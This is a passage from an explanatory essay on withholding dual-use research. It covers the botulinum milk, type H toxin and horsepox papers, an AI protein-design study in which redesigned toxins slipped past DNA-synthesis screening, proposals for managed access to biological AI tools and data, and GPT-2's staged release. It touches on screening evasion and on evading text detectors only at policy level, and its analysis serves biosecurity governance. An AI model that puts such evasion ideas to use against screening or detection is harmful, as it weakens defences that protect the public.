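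Alberts agreed with Wein that dairies had changed their pasteurisation since the September 2001 attacks, and that the original estimate of casualties might be too high. But not every dairy had made the changes. Alberts saw "everything to be gained" from alerting the public and state governments, who could help federal officials get the remaining dairies to comply, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). This was a stronger argument than a general appeal to scientific openness, because a confidential briefing could have informed federal officials but would have put little pressure on dairies and state governments. Wein also wanted the public to consider whether removing the threat was worth an extra cent on a half-gallon of milk, which people could not do without knowing about the danger.

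HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes the objection that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences. This is a reasonable complaint about who should bear the risk of a mistake. But the department was not a neutral judge either. The paper it wanted to stop also criticized weak guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of the department.

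The department could only ask, because Wein and Liu were not federal employees and had no federal funding for the study, and the government can classify only information that it produces, owns or controls. Kennedy's exception for classified work therefore gave officials a real option for the 1918 virus, which government scientists had rebuilt, but hardly any for the milk paper. NSABB could not help because it first met two days after the paper came out.

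No known attack has used the method Wein and Liu analysed. It is harder to tell whether their paper made milk safer, because the industry had begun to change its practice before they published.

### The toxin reported as type H

Biologists had known of seven types of botulinum toxin, labelled A to G, since 1970. In October 2013 a team under Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The team had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, named it type H, and said that no available antitoxin could neutralise it. Arnon asked to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence in case someone used it to make a weapon. The journal agreed and waived its rule requiring authors to deposit such sequences in a public database.

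David Hooper, one of the editors, considered the discovery important enough to announce at once. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed, and she quoted Ron Fouchier asking why the authors could not wait until then. One of the journal's reviewers had similarly advised the authors to hold everything back for a year or two. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought the paper had little value without it.

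Many biosecurity experts approved of the redaction. David Relman called it "responsible and prudent" in an NPR interview (2013), and he and five colleagues praised the journal in an editorial, *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013). Three of the six had been on opposite sides of the earlier dispute over Fouchier's H5N1 paper: Relman and Michael Osterholm had voted against publishing it, while Michael Imperiale had supported publication. The six knew of no previous case in which a life-sciences journal had removed data for security reasons. They also raised questions that nobody had settled before the papers appeared: how responsible scientists would obtain the sequence, who would count as responsible, and whether the withholding would ever end.

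It was unclear who had approved the redaction. The journal's editors wrote in an editorial that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, corrected them on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services. Officials had spoken to Arnon about his research, but they had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had told reporters that it acted at the request of federal agencies, but it later withdrew that statement. NSABB took no part. The authors and the journal had therefore made the decision alone.

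Federal officials wanted the bacterium so they could test their stockpiled treatments against its toxin. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) traces their attempts to get it. The CDC first asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met representatives of the CDC, NIH, the Department of Defense and the FBI, and according to an army scientist who attended, all of them asked for it. That September an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he was ready to "declare defeat". The CDC finally received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

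Other specialists also failed to get the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for it several times, and said that Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a weapon, and said that even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients poisoned by the new toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, could obtain neither the strain nor the sequence. The editors said afterwards that they had expected Arnon's team to share both with reputable scientists. Either they had not made sharing a condition of publication, or nobody had enforced it.

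The redaction kept the sequence secret, as far as is known. Arnon worried about hackers and requests under California's public records law, and he told the editors that his team had deleted sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

Later tests undermined the claim that the toxin was an eighth type. Working from the redacted papers, Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, suspected that it was a hybrid of types A and F, and he questioned whether anyone had checked that the antitoxins in the California tests worked properly. He could not prove either point without access to the material. Once the CDC had the strain, its scientists and a group at the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin in mice and in cultured nerve cells, and found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralised it completely. The toxin was a hybrid, and the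 part that antibodies recognise closely resembled type A, so an antitoxin against type A worked on it. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team might have used an older antitoxin that had lost strength, but she called this a guess. Researchers still recognise seven types, and *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* gives two later names for the toxin, both reflecting its mixed structure.

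The correction became public in December 2014, when NPR reported it in *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*. FDA scientists published the sequence the same month because they already knew of the CDC's early results. They had to determine it again from the bacterium because the original sequence was still secret. By then, readers had gone without the sequence for 14 months.

Withholding almost certainly slowed the correction, but the missing sequence was only part of the cause. The CDC waited more than two years for the strain, then took less than a year to show that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. If Arnon had handed over the strain in 2012, officials could probably have known this before the papers appeared, and the journal would have had no reason to redact them. The sequence would have given other laboratories a second way to check. Johnson told NPR that his group could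 have used it to study the toxin directly.

The journal's condition for releasing the sequence was also awkward. It would publish once an antitoxin existed, but a suitable one was already in the stockpile, and the scientists best able to discover this could not get the material. During those years the secrecy protected the public from a danger that doctors could already treat. If the danger had been as great as Arnon believed, the secrecy would have delayed work on a treatment.

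California's health department defended its caution by saying that it seldom dealt with such discoveries and that there was no immediate threat. In a commentary on the CDC's study, Keim praised Arnon's team for recognising the risk and the journal for publishing the warning without the details. But he thought the team could have shared the strain earlier, perhaps before publication, and sent the sequence to other researchers under confidential agreements. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research hold such data, or that a fixed date be set for its release, to prevent scientists from using secrecy against their rivals. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues concluded that too much caution can itself make a risk harder to assess, and that at least limited disclosure would probably have been safer here.

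### Horsepox and knowledge that is already public

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox and is not known to cause serious disease in people. In January 2018 the virologist David Evans of the University of Alberta and two co-authors described in *PLOS ONE* how they had made the virus from synthetic DNA. One co-author, Seth Lederman, ran Tonix, a company that hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics were concerned about smallpox rather than horsepox itself, because similar work could bring back a disease that health workers had eradicated by 1980 and against which few people now have immunity.

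*Science* and *Nature Communications* had declined the paper. Kai Kupferschmidt reported for *Science*'s news service that an editor at the journal told the authors the paper offered too little new biology to justify the work of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE* sent it to a standing committee on dual-use research, which agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The committee reasoned that the authors had used methods that other scientists had already applied to viruses such as polio and influenza, and had added nothing that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox.

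Fauci and Gerberding had made much the same argument about the 1918 virus, that withholding another paper hinders science without protecting anyone if capable readers could already do the work it describes. Evans added that the world had to accept that such synthesis was possible and decide how to deal with it.

Critics replied that knowing the separate methods is different from knowing that they will work together on a large and complicated virus. A successful demonstration removes that doubt, which gives anyone who has been hesitating more reason to try. A published account also gathers scattered knowledge in one place. Lewis and colleagues argue that secrecy does little to keep easily rediscovered information from a sophisticated group, which will find it anyway, but that rediscovering it may be too hard for many less skilled people. Whether "already public" is a good reason to publish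 therefore depends on which of these groups poses the greater threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, also questioned the project's benefit, since governments already held smallpox vaccines, including a newer and safer one.

The objection that the work demonstrated synthesis was possible was stronger against doing the experiment than against publishing the paper. Evans had told a WHO committee in late 2016 that the synthesis had worked, and newspapers had reported it by the summer of 2017. By January 2018 anyone interested already knew, so *PLOS ONE* could have withheld only the details, which its committee's reasoning mainly addressed. As with H5N1, the time to object was before the work began, but a company with a product to develop funded the horsepox work.

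### Grounds for the four decisions

| Case | Who decided | What readers did not get | Main ground for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | *Science* and *Nature*, with NSABB's support | Nothing | Value for pandemic preparation; techniques already in use |
| Botulinum toxin in milk, 2005 | PNAS, against the government's request | The whole paper, for four weeks | Need to press dairies and states to act |
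| Toxin reported as type H, 2013 | The authors and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* | The genetic sequence, for 14 months | Belief that no antitoxin worked |
| Horsepox, 2018 | *PLOS ONE*, on its committee's advice | Nothing | Methods already known; possible vaccine |

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to any of these papers. That is weak evidence in favour of publishing, because such attacks are rare regardless of what journals publish.

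The scale of the possible harm does not explain which paper had details withheld. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst outcome of the type H discovery was a new weapon of terror, since even very poisonous toxins are hard to spread widely, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilisation. Influenza and smallpox spread from person to person, unlike toxins. Yet both virus papers appeared in full, and only the toxin paper was published without its details.

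The availability of defences fits the decisions better. Officials could point to drugs and vaccines for the 1918 virus, and governments had smallpox vaccines, but Arnon's team believed that nothing would work against type H. It is sensible to consider defences, since a treatment reduces the harm that misuse can do. But someone has to test whether a defence works, and in 2013 the journal accepted the team's claim before any independent laboratory could check it.

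## Controlled access to sensitive results: the 2025 protein-design study

In October 2025 *Science* published a study without some of its data and code, and a nonprofit organisation became responsible for deciding who could have the rest. Officials had failed to arrange a similar system for the H5N1 papers in 2012, and the journal that redacted the type H papers in 2013 had left it to the authors to share the withheld material. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the study, wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that he knew of no earlier case of a leading journal formally endorsing tiered access.

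### A weakness in DNA screening

Biologists who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many companies check the customer and the requested sequence to avoid unknowingly supplying the DNA for a toxin or a dangerous virus. Their software has mostly flagged sequences similar to known harmful ones.

In October 2023 Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin and asked DNA companies to screen thousands of the resulting designs. Nearly all the designs passed. A White House biosecurity official at the workshop told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute the paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

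Horvitz's team followed the computer-security custom of keeping a flaw confidential until a fix is available. They worked with DNA companies, makers of screening software and government officials, and extended the test from ricin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Around July 2024 they described the weakness to the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, and told them where to get updated software.

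*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that updates to screening software greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins, though the software still missed some. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues), found signs that current design tools cannot yet reliably redesign a protein so that it both still works and evades screening.

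The people responsible for the defence had what they needed more than a year before publication, unlike the federal officials in the type H case.

### Deciding what to publish

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the main screening systems had dealt with the original problem within a week or two. The team then spent 18 months to nearly two years working out what to publish. Some experts they consulted thought that nobody should ever share information about such large risks, while others thought that nobody could build defences without it.

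In December 2024, the team posted an early version of the paper that left out much of the detail. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected their first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz remembered the peer reviewers asking for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. The reviewers needed those details to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions. But Horvitz told The Tech that the team wanted to prevent malicious readers from reproducing the designs.

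To settle what could go into the paper, the authors considered the marginal risk of each item. Anyone with enough skill could have set up the same process from the public tools, so the withheld material would mainly save such a person work. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, said that this comparison allowed them to publish more than they otherwise would have. The paper contains much that the early version lacked. The authors sorted the rest into three tiers, with the most hazardous last:

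1. the redesigned protein sequences;
2. those sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged;
3. the code, which other researchers might need to reproduce the results or build better screening systems.

### How IBBIS handles requests

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to all three tiers. It is an independent organisation in Geneva that grew out of a proposal by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*.

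Applicants tell IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Applicants need a link to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. Approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms before they receive anything. If a request is rejected, the applicant gets a list of the reasons and can dispute them. Alexanian, who is also IBBIS's technical lead, said that most people should be able to get access and that the rules mainly define who should not.

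Microsoft paid for an endowment meant to support the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can no longer run it. The scheme also allows declassification "when risks subside", but Microsoft's description gives no date and no test for deciding when that has happened.

The scheme only partly follows the advice Paul Keim gave after the type H dispute. It has no fixed release date, and its third party, IBBIS, is not a complete outsider, because Alexanian works there and helped write the paper. Several of her co-authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so a rival company that wanted the data might reasonably ask who sits on the committee.

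Microsoft's accounts, published within days of the paper while the scheme was a pilot, do not give the number of requests or approvals. Alexanian said at the time that she hoped a number of people would get access. The scheme was still in use in July 2026, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues withheld the supplementary data from a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and referred readers to IBBIS. The number of approvals would be better evidence of access than the written rules, since the editors' expectation of sharing had little effect in the type H case.

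In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), Alfonso Valencia, who directs life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, called the withheld software further evidence of the weakness of this kind of defence. He has a point, because a screening system that works only while attackers lack the test results will not work for long. James Diggans, a co-author of the study who works at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, noted that its AI tools were already two years old when it appeared, and he wanted the exercise repeated every six months. If design tools improve that fast, keeping one set of results secret can only give screeners time to update their systems.

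### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

IBBIS controls access to the output of one study, but the AI tools behind it remain open to anyone. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that developers check who uses the riskier tools of this kind. The voluntary framework has four risk levels, and the checks depend on the level and on whether the user gets the whole model or only API access.

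| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks for hosted access are looser at levels 2 to 4 because the host keeps control of the model. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, a user may also have to join a video call or present government identification, and provide evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer checks funding documents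 or speaks to a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are milder than the ones DNA companies apply to orders for hazardous sequences, because the tools produce only designs.

A tool's level depends on how much it could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The level may rise if the developers trained the tool on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything known in nature, or if it works across many organisms. These criteria leave a lot to judgement. One of the report's examples, a model that covers much of life but that nobody has tested in the laboratory, is at level 2 even though breadth is a reason for a higher level. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to assign levels and that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. A developer who wants many users also has a motive to choose a low level.

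The checks also cost money. A registration form is cheap to set up, but a university laboratory whose staff change every few years may struggle to maintain it, and levels 3 and 4 need people who can judge applications. The report therefore recommends that funders pay for shared platforms to host the tools and vet their users.

Several people interviewed for the report worried that the usual signs of legitimacy unfairly favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to make each decision. Carter and Butchello also argue that hosted access can widen use, because biologists without powerful computers or programming skills can do little with downloaded weights. This holds for those who only want a tool's predictions,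 but a researcher who wants to examine the model or check how its developers built it may still need the weights. The report says that developers should accept reproducibility and peer review as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

Wittmann has a more basic doubt about safeguards on the models. Any tool that can design useful proteins can design harmful ones, and in his words "there is no bad protein", so he would put most of the effort into the wider system, including DNA screening. His argument is strong against filters meant to recognise dangerous designs but weaker against checking users, since a developer can ask who someone is without knowing what a protein does.

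### Biosecurity Data Levels

A developer who cannot get the relevant data may be unable to build a dangerous tool at all. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose controls on the data used to train AI models. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by what a model could learn from it:

- BDL-0 is everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data. It would stay unrestricted.
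- BDL-1 covers the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as host range and stability in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers traits such as transmissibility and resistance to medicines, for virus families likely to infect people.
- BDL-4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

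The restrictions would apply to newly created data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers. The main evidence for them is that models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of training.

At the upper levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they bring their code and can take out only results that someone has checked. Researchers in England already study health records this way. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody has shown such systems can handle large-scale AI training, which may need special computing clusters. Their proposal would also forbid researchers to take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. An outside scientist who doubted a published result could then test the model only inside the same system, so whoever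 grants access would also control who can check the work.

In return, developers might be able to release more models openly, because anyone who wanted to retrain one for harm would lack the data. This depends on the proposal's provisional assumption that models need data on how viruses behave as well as their genetic sequences. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If that approach improves, the levels will need revising.

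The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists can share data quickly. That would help during an outbreak, but it would come too late for the early surveillance that the H5N1 papers were meant to support.

### The American policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to replace the DURC rules. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Projects that might fall into this class need a favourable review by an independent body before they can be funded. One of the seven ways is re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent, so a project like the CDC's reconstruction of the 1918 virus might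 no longer qualify for funding.

The policy has one paragraph on publication, and it is mostly advice. Authors must describe their precautions, any information controls their funder required, and the status of their institution's review if a journal asks them to identify such research in their cover letters. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. The policy does not require government review of manuscripts or mention redaction or tiered access to results.

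Other passages affect what scientists can communicate. Researchers whose projects go to the independent body must submit a plan for reducing risk. The safeguards listed for such plans include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript and managing how information is shared. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research. The definition of serious harm to society can include an "information hazard", so a reviewer could object to a project because of what its results would reveal.

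The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) states in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research. How much it impedes publication in practice will depend on the conditions that funding agencies write into their grants. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued eight days after the policy, gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance and in the meantime kept on hold the research that NIH had already flagged.

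Purely computational research, including the development of AI models that design biological agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban would therefore not have stopped the protein-design study. The US Government instead plans to form a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

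## GPT-2, released in stages in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI research company, published a paper about a family of four language models called GPT-2 but released only the smallest. The CDC had similarly published its work on the 1918 influenza virus but restricted the virus itself. Rebuilding GPT-2 required computing time but no special laboratory. In August two students published their own version of the largest model, and in November OpenAI released the original.

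### Why OpenAI withheld the larger models

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a few lines, the largest version could continue them for several paragraphs. In one published sample, it turned a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story that named a biologist from a university in La Paz, but described the unicorns as having four horns. Users often had to try several times to get text this good.

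OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model because of possible malicious uses. It feared that people would generate deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as misleading news articles and fake social media posts. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

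In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI's staff. They had been trying out the model since 2018 and grew more worried as it improved. One senior member remembered being startled by the quality of the fake news he or she generated with it about Theresa May and Brexit. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned generating long, realistic articles as a possible use of their own similar work. OpenAI's staff did not expect Google to restrict its models, and they wanted to raise the issue first.

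OpenAI also withheld the full GPT-2 model to give AI researchers some practice at withholding one before much more capable models arrived, which it expected within a few years. This makes the decision harder to judge, because the practice could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI concentrated on text generation because GPT-2 was better at it than earlier models. A government might also have used GPT-2 to search through people's messages, but existing models such as Google's BERT were about as good at that. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore have done little to prevent such searches, however serious the danger.

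OpenAI's release of GPT-2 at first appeared to be partial, with no plan to release the rest. In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages, and it later reported on the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated reasons for the release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | To give researchers a much smaller model to experiment with |
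| May | 355 million | To let people assess the models and their effects before the next stage |
| August | 774 million | No misuse found so far, and several beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the previous size; no strong evidence of misuse; help for research on detection; a complete trial of staged release |

Some early accounts give slightly lower parameter counts for the same models.

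### How convincing readers found the text

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the unreleased models. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested the models for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software can recognise text from retrained versions of GPT-2.

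In August OpenAI reported an early result from Cornell. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure measures the combined work of a person and the model.

The Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from models of different sizes, on a scale up to 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. Going from 355 million parameters to 774 million added 0.65 points, and doubling the size again added only 0.19.

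OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release the largest model. The same scores suggest that OpenAI had held back little since August, when it released a model that readers found almost as convincing. Yet in the post announcing the August release, OpenAI said that the early Cornell result had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

A malicious user who wants thousands of fake posts without having to read them cares about how often the model produces nonsense, as well as how credible its articles are. A larger model that needed fewer attempts to produce a good article would be more useful to that person, even if its best articles were no more convincing. A credibility score does not measure the number of attempts, although OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent.

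On the published evidence, the case for withholding only the largest model between August and November was weak. OpenAI had more reason for caution in February, when it did not yet have the scores. But it got the scores from partners with private access, which it could have done without releasing the smaller models. The public releases mainly let OpenAI see how people used GPT-2. By August people were using it to complete computer code, help with grammar and develop systems for answering medical questions, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

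The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on text expressing white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and it could then produce propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was feasible, but not how much the model would help extremists, who can write propaganda themselves.

### Detecting generated text

A website that removes generated text needs a very accurate detector, because most posts are genuine. Suppose a model wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both generated and genuine posts. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would flag only 990 genuine posts.

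In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. In November it released its own detector, which recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. The company did not consider this good enough to use alone. A malicious user could retrain GPT-2, which made its text harder to recognise, or change the method used to pick each word from the model's predictions, which also strongly affected accuracy.

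After nine months, therefore, the problem was better understood, but there was still no adequate defence. A delay is more useful when someone already knows how to build the defence, as with DNA screening software, whose makers would need only a week or two for their first fix.

### The search for misuse

By November OpenAI had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It found no code or instructions for such uses and no cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could train its own model.

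Spammers and petty fraudsters often share tools and advice, so the lack of either is reasonable evidence that few of them were using GPT-2. It is much weaker evidence about a government or a careful group that would keep its methods private. OpenAI might also have failed to recognise the text they produced, because its detector was limited.

This evidence was also limited as a guide to the next release, because the public could download only the smaller models for the first six months. If misuse required the more reliable text of a larger model, nobody would have seen it yet. The students' version of the largest model had been online for about ten weeks when OpenAI made its final release, which left little time to look for misuse.

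The absence of misuse could mean that the staged release had worked, or that GPT-2 was not much use to criminals and propagandists. The record from 2019 is not enough to tell which, but it is evidence against the fear that harm would follow quickly and visibly once anyone could download a model of this kind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team at the time, later compared such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

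### Groups that trained their own versions

OpenAI had published its method and some of its code, so the restriction depended on the cost of training and the cooperation of other researchers. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, described Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. They withheld the largest versions from the public but sent them to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked applicants by searching for their names online. The team also published all the code needed to train such a model, which OpenAI had not done.

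In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never used this type of model before. The project took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google gave him free computing time that he valued at about $43,000.

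Leahy had thought that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed. Within a day of his announcement he was talking to Clark and two of the GPT-2 paper's authors, who told him more about how propagandists might use it. He took the risk more seriously afterwards but still meant to release his model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told him that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm, but that researchers would one day build much more dangerous systems and would need to take their time without others rushing them. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private.

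His model was much weaker than OpenAI's, so withholding it made little practical difference. His decision did show that OpenAI could influence someone it had no authority over, although persuading him took several conversations and an argument from someone outside the company.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduate students at Brown University, were not persuaded, and on 22 August they published their model's weights for anyone to download. Two days earlier, OpenAI had noted that nobody had publicly released a model of this size. Their model was generally slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than its second largest on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

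Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training the model with their code would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students had adapted Grover's code and had no previous experience in language modelling. The whole project used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google because they trained ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have done it for under $10,000.

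Google had a commercial reason to be generous. At first it was much easier to train models like GPT-2 on its chips than on those of its competitor NVIDIA, and published projects demonstrated this to possible customers. According to Gokaslan, the Google team was happy to help but wanted the students to release their model quietly. A supplier of DNA or laboratory equipment might have a similar interest in helping scientists reproduce a restricted result.

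In September, Salesforce, a software company, released a 1.6-billion-parameter model with better controls over the content and style of its text. It had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil-society groups. They gave the researchers a list of questions to consider but did not recommend release. Salesforce kept its answers confidential, so outsiders could not examine its reasoning as they could examine NSABB's published findings on H5N1.

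The withholding period was about six months, counting from February to the Brown release. Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed a malicious user by four to seven months and considers it a partial success. During that time, it hindered people who could run a downloaded model but could not train one. It did little to stop a group with money and some technical skill.

The GPT-2 models from other groups were all reproductions, not leaked copies. In 2022, however, a leak ended Stability AI's attempt to stage the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company gave users hosted access first, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2. Better security can prevent a leak, but it does not stop someone else from training an equivalent model.

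### Whether withholding obstructed countermeasures

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that their release would help researchers combat generated text. Zellers's team had found that a model built to write fake news can also be adapted to recognise it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent others from reproducing the model.

OpenAI's own results support part of this argument. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, but detectors became more accurate and robust when researchers trained them on it. A researcher with only the small models would therefore build a worse detector than a researcher with the largest. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in May by publishing samples of the larger models' text. But researchers cannot use a fixed set of samples to test how well a detector works if a malicious user retrains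 the model or changes how it picks words.

Private access did not meet researchers' needs either. Zellers said that OpenAI offered his team one of the middle-sized models through a demonstration page. They could not see the weights or change how the model chose words, so they built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also first wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. OpenAI restricted access to slow the model's spread, but the restriction gave several capable groups a reason to build their own.

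As in the type H dispute, the people excluded had a legitimate use for what they were denied. That supports giving more researchers access, but it does not by itself justify giving the model to everyone. The Grover team made this distinction when it sent its largest model to researchers and withheld it from the public, although its checks on applicants were very weak.

Research on a model also does not always produce a defence. One academic researcher told Shevlane that wide access to early nuclear technology would not have led to good defences against nuclear weapons. Zellers accepted that even a good text detector works only if websites use it and readers care about the result. When OpenAI published its detector, it warned that malicious users could study the detector to learn how to evade it.

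OpenAI had to approve each research project and named only four partners, so critics could reasonably ask whether it would welcome unfavourable results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large models that others adapt for many uses, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an embarrassing finding.

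### Publicity and precedent

Many language researchers had a simpler objection. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described their reaction as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. Their suspicion grew because OpenAI had let journalists try GPT-2 before other scientists could. The company was also raising money and moving away from being purely a nonprofit.

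Shevlane points out that a laboratory cannot easily warn about a new danger without seeming to boast, because the warning implies that it has built something new and powerful. A sincere warning and a publicity stunt would therefore have looked much alike. OpenAI gave away the full model within nine months, which is some evidence against a plan to profit from exclusive access but doesn't show whether the company wanted attention.

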